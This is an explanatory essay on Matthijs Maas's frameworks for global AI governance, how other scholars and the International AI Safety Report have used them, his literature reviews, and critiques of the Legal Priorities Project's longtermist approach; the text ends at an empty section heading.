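# Matthijs Maas's influence on AI governance scholarship, and the criticisms of his approach

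## What does Maas argue about governing AI?

AI governance means steering artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, treaties, technical standards, company policies and the institutions behind them. AI crosses borders easily, but international rules for it are patchy and mostly non-binding. Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that a hundred other states had joined none.

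Matthijs Maas is a legal scholar who studies what those international arrangements should look like. According to his University of Copenhagen profile, he took a master's degree in international relations at Edinburgh and worked at a security think tank in The Hague and at the Dutch embassy in Beirut. He completed a doctorate in law at Copenhagen in 2021, supervised by Hin-Yan Liu and Kristian Lauta. At Cambridge he was a research associate at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and he is still an associate fellow of the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER's *Matthijs Maas* page also lists him as head of AI research at the Legal Priorities Project, whose members chose legal research questions by their expected effect on the world's largest problems. That organisation is now the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), where he is a senior research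 fellow. He has written several long literature reviews and the book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Oxford University Press, 2025), which grew out of his thesis and has more than 600 pages and 3,000 footnotes.

Maas's central claim in the book is that the course of AI is a human choice, and that many approaches to governing it are too static. In his online summary of the thesis, *‘Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change’ (PhD dissertation)*, he asks how to govern a changing technology, in a changing world, with governance systems that may themselves change. He uses an existing body of theory as a "lens" for each of these three changes, and applies all three lenses to ordinary civilian AI, military AI, and the highly capable systems he labels advanced AI.

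### Sociotechnical change

Maas argues that regulation should target sociotechnical change rather than the device itself. Sociotechnical change is a change that a technology makes possible in what people can do or how they relate to each other. The idea comes from technology law, especially the work of the Australian scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, who argued that legal problems arise when people can do things, make things and form connections that were not feasible before. She later sat on the committee that examined Maas's thesis, according to Uniavisen's *Online PhD defence* notice.

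In the 2020 article *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, Liu, Maas and colleagues mostly sided with Jack Balkin in an older dispute between American lawyers. Ryan Calo had proposed that regulators identify the essential qualities of robots and derive the legal consequences from them. Balkin replied that such qualities depend on how people use a technology at a given moment. He observed that a scholar writing in 1991 would have considered freedom from state control essential to the internet. By 1999, lawyers were worrying about online filtering and surveillance. Maas returned to the theme in the mock interview *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, where he named "technology" as the most misused word in technology law.

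In a chapter for an Oxford handbook, *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021), Maas turned the idea into a set of questions for regulators. He criticised the habits of making separate rules for each AI application and of looking at AI only through its effects on one existing field of law. Laws on deepfakes, or realistic forged recordings, are a good example of the first. In 2019 Virginia banned the use of deepfakes in non-consensual pornography, and within months California and China adopted rules on specific uses. Liu and colleagues thought these laws worthwhile but narrow, since the deeper danger may be that people stop trusting any recording, even a genuine one.

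In Maas's approach, a regulator first asks whether an AI application has caused a change that gives good reason for new rules. Novelty alone is not enough. If so, the regulator then asks what kind of problem the change poses. Maas distinguishes six kinds, shown here with simple illustrative examples.

| Kind of problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Ethical challenges | Police use face recognition to follow peaceful protesters |
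| Security threats | A hostile state floods an election campaign with forged video |
| Safety risks | A self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian |
| Structural change | Software that can locate nuclear submarines makes rival states less sure that their deterrents would survive |
| Common benefits | States pool data so that AI can detect illegal logging, which helps all of them |
| Governance disruption | Forged recordings weaken the evidence that human rights investigators depend on |

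The sorting matters because each kind of problem calls for different tools. Safety tests and liability rules suit the car, but they would do nothing about the submarine-tracking software, which causes trouble because it works well. To address that problem, the rival states would have to reach some understanding.

To help regulators also decide where to intervene, Maas describes AI as a stack of four layers, according to Rayón-Viña (2026) in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*. The bottom layer is computational techniques, such as a method for training neural networks. Techniques produce capabilities, such as matching a face to a photograph. Companies and governments use these capabilities in applications, such as police cameras. The top layer is the impacts of applications on behaviour, social relations and power. For example, people may avoid a demonstration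 because they expect the cameras to identify them. These impacts are the reason to regulate, but a rule may apply to a lower layer. Chesterman reports that Maas doubts the value of banning techniques, because they can be used for both good and bad ends or do not match any identifiable harm, and that for advanced AI he prefers to focus on capabilities.

Maas draws on David Collingridge's dilemma about when to control a technology. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but control has become difficult by the time the harm is plain. Maas borrows this dilemma and the notion of sociotechnical change, and adds the six kinds of problem and the four-layer stack for AI.

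### Legal disruption

The second lens concerns how AI affects the content of law, the ways officials make and enforce it, and its political foundations. In *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), Maas argued that technology alters legal situations directly, by creating new things or letting people act in new ways, and indirectly, by changing people's desires or incentives. He named development, displacement and destruction as three possible results for the international legal order. In their 2020 article, Maas, Liu, the philosopher John Danaher and three others built these into a general model. By the time he wrote *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (2021), Maas was using the term "governance disruption", which he kept for the book.

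The 2020 model has two stages. It starts with a "disruptive moment", when people in the legal system come to see some use of AI as a legal problem. Liu and colleagues set the bar high, and count only cases in which AI displaces core legal assumptions, subverts legal principles or distorts the working of the system. To explain how such moments come about they use the concept of an affordance, a possibility for action that something offers to someone. The psychologist James Gibson coined it for animals and their surroundings. Following another psychologist, Vlad Glăveanu, they describe three obstacles that can keep a possibility from becoming reality:

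- Nobody has invented the means. Governments wished for total surveillance long before they had the sensors and software for it.
- The means exist but nobody has noticed the use, as with an undiscovered security flaw in a computer system.
- People know of the use but norms hold them back. In 2019 two American writers proposed giving AI a role in the control of US nuclear weapons, and serious objections stood in the way.

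When any of these obstacles falls, disruption can follow. One invention may therefore unsettle the law several times, years apart, and the later disruptions can come from a new idea for using it or a weaker taboo against its use, without any new technology.

In the model's second stage, the legal system responds. Legal development means that lawmakers or judges adapt the rules while keeping the existing order. The model uses Bennett Moses's list of four situations that can prompt it. The law may have a gap, as when no rule covers a global face recognition network. It may be uncertain, for instance about whether an autonomous system counts as an agent or an object when a court assigns blame. An existing law may have the wrong scope. Some scholars argue, for example, that a loophole in American company law lets an AI system control a limited liability company. Or a law may become obsolete,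 as the rules on prisoners of war might if machines replaced soldiers.

In legal displacement, officials use AI to do what the law used to do. In the milder version, they automate the enforcement of a rule that remains in place, as when cameras identify a speeding driver and a computer issues the penalty. In the stronger version, designers replace the rule by shaping the surroundings so that people cannot take the unwanted option or never notice it. This part of the model draws on Lawrence Lessig, who treated law as one of four means of regulating behaviour, alongside social norms, markets and architecture, and on Roger Brownsword's work on control by technical design. Displacement can also lead back to legal development. When Wisconsin judges relied on a commercial program to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, *State v. Loomis* set off a debate about whether courts may use such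 opaque tools.

Maas sees opportunities as well as dangers in AI for international law, since it could help states monitor and enforce treaties on arms, human rights or the environment. But in the mock interview he would limit automation to parts of international law that are wholly uncontested, and he warns that the systems could be tricked with false data.

Legal destruction occurs when the response fails. Liu and colleagues distinguish a soft form, erosion, from a hard one, decline. Cyberweapons illustrate erosion. Governments have seen the problem for years, but the response has failed because of political deadlock and because it is difficult to prove who launched an attack or to check that a state is keeping its promises. Decline, which they treat as more speculative, would happen if AI helped enough people evade or defy the law, for example with printed patterns that confuse surveillance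 cameras. According to Rayón-Viña, Maas's book also considers how people could use AI as a weapon against law, to undermine elections or exploit the weaknesses of multilateral institutions.

A single technology can produce all three outcomes. Drones have created a need for new rules on privacy and no-fly zones, given police forces a new way to watch people, and helped gangs smuggle drugs past the usual controls.

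The three outcomes come from Maas's 2019 article, according to a footnote in the 2020 article. But he co-wrote the account of disruptive moments, while he was a doctoral fellow in a research group that Liu coordinated.

### Regime complexity

The third lens concerns institutions rather than law. A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping international institutions on one issue with no clear hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the concept in a 2004 article on plant genetic resources such as seeds. Agreements on farming, biodiversity and intellectual property all affected these resources. Chesterman notes that later scholars have debated whether the definition must include the lack of hierarchy.

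AI governance fits this description because bodies for trade, human rights, telecommunications, civil aviation and cybersecurity already exist, and each deals with AI in its own field. Their rules may conflict, leave gaps or reinforce one another. Critics of such fragmentation say that powerful states can pick the forum that suits them and that weaker states lose out. Its defenders answer that several centres of authority can try different solutions, and that nobody can capture all of them at once. Maas, who had examined the case for centralising AI governance in a 2020 paper, leans towards this polycentric view in the book because he expects a plural system to adapt faster as the technology changes. He thinks AI governance can work without a single worldwide treaty.

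He does not stop at describing the fragments. The last main chapter of the book is a procedure in five steps for anyone who studies or designs an AI regime:

1. Examine its origins: why anyone would want the new regime, and whether it is politically viable.
2. Map the existing landscape, meaning the institutions that already deal with the issue and the links between them.
3. Follow the trends, and ask whether the institutions are drifting apart or growing together.
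4. Assess the consequences of that pattern for effectiveness and legitimacy.
5. Choose strategies that keep the whole effective, resilient and coherent.

One strategy relies on epistemic communities, networks of experts whose recognised knowledge gives them influence over policy. Chesterman explains that, in military AI, Maas is willing to let small, informal, like-minded groups settle norms first, even if this leads to more fragmentation. The concepts in this third lens come from the study of global governance. Maas's contribution was to apply them to AI, order the questions into a procedure, and join this lens to the other two.

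### Crewless ships through the three lenses

Crewless cargo ships can illustrate how the lenses fit together, though this analysis is not Maas's own. The example starts from Chesterman's passing remark that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel.

Under the first lens, the software that recognises other vessels and plans a route matters less than its consequences. No captain is on board to answer for the voyage or speak to a coastguard. A regulator who considered these consequences would find a safety risk in collisions, a security threat in remote hijacking, a structural change as seafaring jobs move ashore or vanish, and an ethical challenge when a crewless ship passes people in the water. A regulator who looked only at the software might write just a standard for navigation programs.

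The law could then change in three ways. Development would involve lawmakers redefining a ship and assigning the captain's duties to a person on land. Displacement would occur if a port authority required software that cannot steer into a protected area, leaving little need for fines. Destruction would follow if states failed to agree and owners registered their ships wherever the rules were loosest, until the old crew requirements bound hardly anyone.

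Naval law offers a precedent for that last outcome, which Liu and colleagues take from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof. Early treaties required warships to warn civilian vessels before firing and to rescue survivors, on the assumption that warships sailed on the surface and had room to spare. Submarines did not fit that assumption. Customary law changed, and the treaty rules became what Crootof calls "jurisprudential space junk".

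Under the third lens, the regulator would go through the five steps. The first is to find out which shipping nations want common rules and which profit from having none. The map would include the International Maritime Organization, which sets safety standards for shipping, the International Labour Organization, which protects seafarers, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and the private insurers whose conditions shipowners can rarely ignore. If these bodies were moving towards different definitions of who commands a ship with no crew, a captain on land might be responsible under one set of rules but not another, and victims of a collision would not know whom to sue. A sensible, modest strategy might then be to seek a shared definition of the person in charge, which each body could write into its own rules.

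## Who has used his frameworks, and for what?

Regime complexity has spread most widely of the three lenses, mostly through work that Maas co-wrote before he finished his doctorate. Tracing its influence takes some care because scholars who cite him sometimes rely on his argument and sometimes only point the reader to a relevant book. Others describe AI governance in the same terms without citing him, because they have read the same older literature.

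### Should one body govern AI?

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States vetoed the plan at the G7, and negotiations moved to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies. Against this background, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked to the history of other international regimes for lessons on governing AI. They defined centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised, because the World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most of it, while environmental protection is highly decentralised. They took their definitions of a regime complex from the political scientist Amandine Orsini and her co-authors, and of fragmentation from Frank Biermann and his co-authors.

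Two considerations favoured a central body, the first of which was political power. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. No institution had the authority to settle the conflict between ozone and climate policy, and states took nearly three decades to fix it. The WTO, by contrast, is so strong that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. The second consideration was efficiency. When many bodies deal with one issue, each needs its own secretariat and machine-learning experts, who are scarce, and poorer states and campaign groups cannot afford to attend every meeting.

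The slow pace of international negotiations counted against centralisation. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties. Negotiations on new technologies tend to be especially slow when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI.

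Cihon and colleagues also worried that a central institution would be brittle. Lobbyists would need to capture only one body, and a public failure could discredit better proposals that came later. A regime complex would fail in the same way only if all its parts failed at once. But they recognized that a regime complex is also open to capture, since powerful actors can send delegates to every forum and small ones cannot.

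The hardest problem they raised for supporters of a central body was the trade-off between breadth and depth. Strict rules deter states from joining, so rules that everyone accepts are usually weak. Negotiators diluted the Paris climate agreement so that the US president could join without Senate approval, and the United States later left anyway. A central AI body appeals mainly because it would be both strong and inclusive, but this trade-off suggests that it could not be both. One way around this is to split the subject up. For military AI, separate treaties could cover testing standards, liability and limits on use, and major powers might ratify at least some of them.

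The last two considerations, forum shopping and policy coordination, could favour either side. Forum shopping, in which states choose the venue that suits them, let rich countries move intellectual property out of a UN trade body and eventually into the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also won a ban after leaving a stalled forum for a new one. On policy coordination, a central body can keep rules consistent, but scattered institutions sometimes organise themselves. Separate trade agreements merged into the WTO, for example, although this took decades.

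Cihon and colleagues concluded that the result would depend on the institution's design, and that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Since fragmentation would persist for now, they recommended that researchers monitor whether different bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps such as AI-enabled cyberwarfare. The methods would include expert surveys, maps of the links between institutions, and software that compares their documents.

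The paper is a useful checklist, but it does not settle the question in its title. The three authors did not weight the six considerations, and they chose historical cases, mainly from trade and the environment, to illustrate each one. They also conceded that the main obstacle might be geopolitical, in which case a new institution would only add complexity. Later writers could therefore borrow individual arguments without accepting an overall conclusion.

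### Who took up the argument

Scholars who borrow these arguments mostly cite a second version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, which the same three authors published in *Global Policy* later in 2020.

In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Tallberg, Erman and colleagues cite both versions. Most of them are political scientists at Stockholm University, and their article sets out an agenda for future research. They say twice that research on the global governance of AI is still young, and both times they name Maas's 2021 thesis and an article by Lewin Schmitt as exceptions. Later they call the thesis "a pioneering effort" in the study of AI governance as a regime complex, but they take no finding from it at that point. They then recommend that researchers measure the scale, diversity and density of the regime complex, dimensions they take from Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni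 and Oliver Westerwinter.

They rely more on *Fragmentation and the Future*, which they cite twice, for the conclusion that AI governance is strongly decentralised and for the claim that it forms a regime complex. They also have evidence of their own. A Council of Europe inventory lists 166 AI initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, against 154 by national authorities, and no institution had become the core regulator. The citation therefore supports a conclusion they could have reached without it. They briefly mention the conference paper on centralisation as an example of research into whether more centralisation is possible.

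Tallberg and colleagues engage more closely with a 2019 article by Maas that predates the three-lens framework. In it, Maas drew lessons for military AI from nuclear arms control and argued that institutions could slow the spread of military AI. Tallberg and colleagues discuss it alongside a study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe of the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe put more stress on mistrust and the fear that other states would cheat.

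Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, made the fullest use of the 2020 argument. They were responding to calls for a new AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. They proposed instead to strengthen what they call a weak regime complex, in which a few institutions draw on each other's work but most operate separately. They cite *Fragmentation and the Future* for four points:

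- A fragmented landscape lets countries and companies follow different policies and standards.
- Centralised institutions are often brittle, which is a particular risk when the technology changes quickly.
- A regime complex can adapt to new technology and bring in many kinds of participant, including the big technology companies.
- Campaign groups with little money may be unable to take part in many forums.

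The second and third points support their recommendation, and the first and fourth count against it. Roberts and colleagues make real use of the work, since these trade-offs inform their reasoning on both sides. But they reach a verdict, which Cihon, Maas and Kemp did not, and they base much of it on other arguments. Nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to obtain, whereas AI is harder to control at a single point. States also have no agreement that AI threatens human survival, as they did about nuclear weapons. Climate policy offered a precedent too, because after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, governments relied less on one central bargain and more on action by cities, companies and individual states.

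Roberts and colleagues introduce the term "regime complex" without a footnote. When they explain how such a system produces gradual progress, they cite Robert Keohane and David Victor's 2011 article on climate change. It seems fair to credit Maas and his co-authors with some of the trade-offs, but not the concept.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, is the clearest case of work that reaches the same idea from other sources. Klein and Patrick take their definition from Karen Alter and Kal Raustiala, their climate example from Keohane and Victor, and their cyberspace example from Joseph Nye. None of their 193 notes refers to Maas's thesis or to his work with Cihon and Kemp. They write that few analysts had explicitly framed AI governance as a regime complex, although Cihon, Maas and Kemp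 had done so four years earlier.

Many of Klein and Patrick's arguments are nevertheless similar to those Cihon and colleagues made in 2020. They value a regime complex because different groups of states can handle different problems and some groups can move faster than a universal body. They also warn about gaps, duplication and forum shopping. They found these points in the general literature, including Nye's paper on cyberspace, which Cihon and colleagues also used. The overlap suggests that much of the 2020 argument applied standard ideas to AI.

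Five of the Carnegie Endowment notes cite Maas, but always for his and José Jaime Villalobos's review of proposed institutions. He may have had some indirect influence, because Klein and Patrick cite Tallberg and colleagues' expectation that several overlapping institutions will emerge.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, a much more prominent publication, makes minor use of Maas's 2025 book. Governments initiated the report, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) devote two short paragraphs to problems that cross borders, and Maas wrote or co-wrote four of the six works cited there.

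| Work by Maas | What the report cites it for |
|---|---|
| *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) | Many challenges in AI governance have an international dimension |
| *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (2024, with 16 others) | Without coordination, countries struggle with cross-border harms, firms that move to avoid strict rules, and incompatible standards |
| *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020, with Cihon and Kemp) | Coordination limits national sovereignty and experiments with regulation, and negotiations can drag on |
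| *Innovation-Proof Global Governance for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) | Coordination can leave countries less room to adapt rules to their own circumstances |

The book is cited only in passing, for a general statement that almost any book on the subject could support and that does not depend on the three lenses. The other three works support more specific claims about the benefits and drawbacks of coordination.

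Maas was also close to the people who produced the report. Stephen Clare, one of its two lead writers, and Malcolm Murray, who led a chapter, co-wrote the 2024 paper with him. Bengio and colleagues list Maas as an informal reviewer and LawAI as one of the civil society organisations that reviewed the text. These ties make the four references weaker evidence that his work has spread beyond his own circle, though such overlaps are common in a small field and are no reason to think the citations undeserved.

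Two other passages nearby deal with matters that Maas's first two lenses were designed for. The first concerns rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. These rules may miss systems that matter, because developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers. This point is close to Maas's warning against rules that target the device instead of its effects, but Bengio and colleagues cite Toby Ord and Sara Hooker for it. In the second passage, they discuss whether existing liability law can cope with harms for which developers, deployers and users share responsibility. Such legal uncertainty is a central subject of the legal disruption model, but Bengio and colleagues again cite other authors.

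### The technology triad

Maas has developed the second lens mainly with collaborators. In 2023 he and the philosopher Jeroen Hopster proposed the "technology triad", a model that links technology, values and regulation. Ethicists had studied how technology and moral values shape each other, and lawyers had studied how technology and law shape each other. Hopster and Maas thought the two groups had paid too little attention to each other and had each overlooked some of AI's effects as a result.

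They distinguish between first-order problems and second-order disruptions. People can deal with a first-order problem using existing norms, as when lawyers ask how the rules of war apply to an autonomous weapon. A second-order disruption casts doubt on the norms themselves. For example, if nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the weapon does, it may no longer be clear that the old rules make sense.

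The triad draws attention to indirect effects. A technology may change the law, which may then change what people value, or it may change values first and unsettle the law as a result. To apply the method, a researcher first identifies a disruption, then compares how ethicists and lawyers have explained it, and finally combines the two accounts to look for indirect effects and possible responses. The responses can come from either field, so an ethicist who would normally suggest a change in design might find that a change in regulation works better.

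Their historical example is privacy. Digital services wore down the older idea of privacy as secrecy, and someone who looked only at technology and values might have expected privacy to keep fading. But in 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Hopster and Maas argue protected something closer to the appropriate flow of information. Patients who tell a doctor about an illness, for example, have given up secrecy but would still object if the doctor told their employer. On this account, the GDPR was meant to preserve privacy and also helped redefine it.

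Generative AI could change people's values and, through them, the law. If anyone can produce competent pictures in a stranger's style, people may come to value human creativity differently. Intellectual property law relies on ideas such as creativity and inventiveness, so lawmakers might have to reconsider what it should protect. At work, people who use a language model still take the blame for bad output but get less credit for good output. As more jobs consist of supervising such systems, workers may find it harder to claim any achievement as their own, which could create pressure to change labour law.

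The triad adds something new to the 2020 model of legal disruption, which concentrated on how technology affects law. But the privacy example is an interpretation made after the event. To test it, researchers would need to compare how attitudes changed in places with and without a law like the GDPR. Because Maas is one of the triad's two authors, it extends his own work and is not evidence that others have adopted his frameworks.

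The second lens has seen less independent use. Tallberg and colleagues describe three ways international rules may come to cover AI. States can reinterpret an existing rule, add to it, or create a new one. They cite "Maas 2020" for the first and third, and credit the second to Martina Kunz and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, with the example of a 2015 amendment on self-driving vehicles to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. All three are forms of what Maas calls legal development. Displacement and destruction, the more distinctive parts of his model, do not appear in the passage. The preprint's reference list has no entry matching "Maas 2020". The only works of his it lists from that year are the two papers with Cihon and Kemp, so a reader cannot tell which text is cited.

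Chesterman comes closer to the core of the idea. In his review, he says one of the book's strengths is that Maas considers how AI is changing the structures of global governance as well as challenging them. But he assesses the lens without applying it to a problem of his own.

### Why the lenses have spread unevenly

Of the three frameworks, sociotechnical change has had the least visible influence on these texts. Roberts and colleagues describe AI as a set of loosely connected problems, and Klein and Patrick divide its governance into four tasks: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security. Either could have used Maas's six kinds of problem, but neither cites them. The basic idea is also hard to trace to him, because a lawyer who wants to regulate the effects of a technology can draw directly on Lyria Bennett Moses's work, as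 Maas did.

Citation totals would hide most of these differences. Google Scholar, for example, counts each citing document once, so the four substantive references to *Fragmentation and the Future* in Roberts and colleagues add one to its total, and the passing reference in the *International AI Safety Report* adds one to the book's. The Carnegie Endowment paper would raise Maas's overall count although its authors took the idea of a regime complex from other people. A database that relies on reference lists would miss "Maas 2020". Totals also split citations of the same ideas between the thesis and the book, and between the two versions of the paper on centralisation.

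Timing probably helped the regime complexity lens catch on. When politicians and company leaders began to call for an IAEA for AI in 2023, sceptics could find relevant arguments in a three-year-old journal article. The other two lenses are ways of analysing problems. They take more work to apply and did not address any single question governments were asking. The book's length and 2025 publication date explain at most part of the difference, since the thesis had set out all three lenses four years earlier.

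## How have his literature reviews been used, and what is said against longtermist legal research?

The review of proposed AI institutions that Klein and Patrick cite is one of several literature reviews Maas worked on in 2023 at the Legal Priorities Project. The reviews mostly organise other people's research, so there is little in them to dispute. The organisation's programme is more contentious, because its founders wanted legal scholars to prioritise protecting future generations.

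### What the reviews contain

The broadest of his literature reviews is *Advanced AI Governance* (November 2023), a guide to research on governing highly capable AI systems and their large-scale risks. Maas sorted this research by purpose. Some clarifies the problem: what future systems might do, who is likely to build them, and what stands in the way of regulation. Some identifies options, meaning who could influence AI and by what means. The rest recommends policies, such as licences for developers, a pause in AI development or a new international agency.

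For instance, the review lists methods for forecasting when very capable AI might arrive, from abstract arguments about economic history to expert surveys and estimates of the computing power required. Maas does not say which method is best. He estimated that he had covered at most 70% of the relevant work, since much of it is unpublished, and he expected the review to go out of date quickly.

In a companion review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, he collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, including "frontier AI" and "artificial general intelligence". Some terms refer to a system's form or how to build it, and others to its effects on society or its most critical capabilities.

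The choice of term can determine whether a law works. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still grew less effective. Maas calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification". Lawmakers regulate a technical category as a stand-in for what they care about, and the category gradually stops matching it. The argument is close to his view that rules should target sociotechnical change.

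Maas and José Jaime Villalobos wrote the third review, *International AI Institutions*. They sorted 49 proposals for new global bodies into seven models, according to the job that each body would do:

- build scientific consensus
- build political consensus and set norms
- coordinate national policies and regulation
- enforce standards or restrictions
- stabilise tense situations and respond to emergencies
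- carry out joint international research
- distribute the benefits of AI, or access to it

To these they added 35 familiar precedents and 24 that other writers had rarely considered.

The entry on scientific consensus is a good example of their approach. Scientific consensus bodies establish shared facts and leave policy decisions to governments. The usual precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Maas and Villalobos also suggest a neglected one, the committee that gives environmental advice to the parties to the Antarctic Treaty. They then describe proposals for AI. One group of researchers wanted a panel that would assess the state of AI every three years and produce quick reports on special issues. Another proposed a Global AI Observatory, which would keep a standard database of AI incidents and a register of crucial systems, and publish an annual report.

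The entry ends with objections to an IPCC-style panel for AI. Scientists had carried out international climate assessments for almost two decades before governments created the IPCC, and there is much less agreement about some of the risks of AI. Climate researchers also have rich data, while people who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need. Maas and Villalobos add that, without decisive evidence about where AI is heading, a panel might provoke disputes among scientists instead of settling them.

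An official with a plan for "an IPCC for AI" could therefore find the precedents, the rival plans and the main objections in a few pages. The review helps less with choosing among the seven models, because Maas and Villalobos left assessing how well each one works to later research. They also cautioned that governments now tend to extend existing rules and bodies instead of creating new ones.

### Who uses them

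Klein and Patrick's paper for the Carnegie Endowment is the clearest case of a policy report that draws on one of these reviews. The clearest case in teaching is *Chapter 4*, a draft chapter on governance by Martinet, Grey and Cizem for a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety. They credit Maas with their definition of AI governance as the study and shaping of the norms, policies, laws and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI, "in ways that positively shape societal outcomes".

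Students who start with this chapter will meet the subject largely in Maas's words. The definition comes from an essay he wrote in 2022 for *Verfassungsblog*, a blog on constitutional law, and not from the reviews. The version in *Advanced AI Governance* is almost the same, except that it ends with helping the world choose what role advanced AI should have in its future. Martinet and colleagues then examine AI through "three different lenses", treating it in turn as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology. These lenses are not Maas's, and the chapter cites Allan Dafoe and Ben Buchanan for them.

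Citation counts are a poor measure of how much Maas's reviews are used. The tracking service Altmetric, using data from the Dimensions database, reports that four publications cite *Advanced AI Governance*. It lists three of them, but two date from 2021 and 2022, before the review existed, so the figure is unreliable. Even an accurate count would miss much of the use of a work like this. Maas asks readers to cite the original sources they find through the review, so the citations of those who do won't show that they used it. He also hoped people would compile course reading lists from it, which citation databases do not usually cover. These few examples neither show that the reviews are widely used nor rule it out.

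### The Legal Priorities Project

Maas joined the Legal Priorities Project through its summer research fellowship. According to the project's overview of its programmes, the fellowship had 148 applicants and 15 participants in 2021, and both Maas and Villalobos stayed on as full-time researchers. The organisation also recruited for its wider cause, longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Of the 473 applicants to its 2022 summer institute, 85% had little or no previous exposure to longtermism.

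The idea for the Project came from an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School, according to the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* page, and the organisation dates from 2020. Effective altruists try to use evidence to work out how they can do the most good. Lawyers more often choose a cause because it matters to them personally or because a community asks for their help. The case for ranking legal research questions is that lawyers who choose this way may never ask whether they could achieve more elsewhere.

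*Existential Advocacy* (2024), by John Bliss, gives the fullest account of how the Project did this ranking. Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, observed 59 of the Project's online meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022. He also interviewed 53 people from the Project and other organisations with similar aims. All of them were concerned with existential risk, the danger of an event that would cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future.

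Bliss calls their approach the "priorities methodology". Its followers start by assuming that any cause might deserve their time, then compare causes by importance (how many people a problem affects, and how badly), neglect (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (how much they could realistically achieve). The Project at first favoured work on engineered pandemics because governments were paying little attention to them and lawsuits over unsafe laboratory practices looked promising. Members considered AI important and neglected too, but could not see what lawyers might do about it. They turned to AI when new openings for legal and political action appeared.

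After choosing a cause, they worked backwards from their goal. In one internal document, they described the goal as a world in which "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded", and conceded that this was far too vague to guide decisions. So the staff asked what would have to happen first. Policymakers would need to know and value research on existential risk. For that, the Project would need relationships with policymakers, and before that, with organisations already active in policy. Members also asked what would happen if they did nothing. When they considered commenting on a United Nations declaration on future generations, they debated at length whether their input would change anything and how else they could spend the time.

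The Project later became the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the team explored problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design before settling on AI. Its stated aims also changed. The Project's purpose was to reduce existential risk and help future generations flourish. LawAI (2026) lists research on AI systems that follow the law, a commentary on the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, and "radical optionality", meaning policies that preserve flexibility while the course of AI is uncertain.

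Someone who rejects longtermism could support all of this work, so objections to the Project's original programme do not automatically apply to LawAI. However, LawAI focuses only on AI because of the earlier ranking.

### Effectiveness and speaking for future people

Bliss found that the priorities methodology was in tension with research on effective campaigning, which suggests that lawyers are more likely to achieve lasting change when they work within a broader movement and have public support. Many of his interviewees feared that a mass campaign would ruin their method, because campaigns thrive on strong emotions, certainty and a shared identity, while they valued doubt, dissent and calm deliberation. One recalled that colleagues in animal welfare used to cry together in meetings, and found nothing similar in work on existential risk.

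Success is also hard to recognise. If a catastrophe does not happen, nobody can be sure that the advocates' work prevented it. This is a serious problem for a method that depends on comparing the likely results of different projects, because its users get little feedback on their estimates.

Lawyers also have difficulty speaking for future people, because they normally take instructions from a client and people who do not yet exist cannot give any. Some interviewees therefore refused to say that they represented future generations. Others relied on modest assumptions, for example that future people will want to survive, have their basic needs met and make their own choices. A lawsuit designed to protect the distant future also might not serve the living plaintiff in whose name the lawyers bring it.

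One interviewee thought it might be "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of people alive today, who tend to neglect unlikely disasters and distant descendants. Most felt accountable to the living as well. Some recognized that advocates who answer only to people who can never object could persuade themselves that whatever suits them is best for the future. To guard against this, they reminded themselves that the $5,000 they might spend on an event about future generations could instead save a child's life.

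Bliss had unusual access, but he was not a detached observer. He discloses that he began taking part in the Project's strategic discussions, agrees that existential risk matters, and invited participants to comment on a draft. His reports of what members did and argued about are more useful as evidence than his praise for their culture of dissent. He does not mention Maas, who joined the Project around the time of the study. Because most interviewees are anonymous, nobody can attribute any of these views to Maas.

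### Does this work distract from present injustice?

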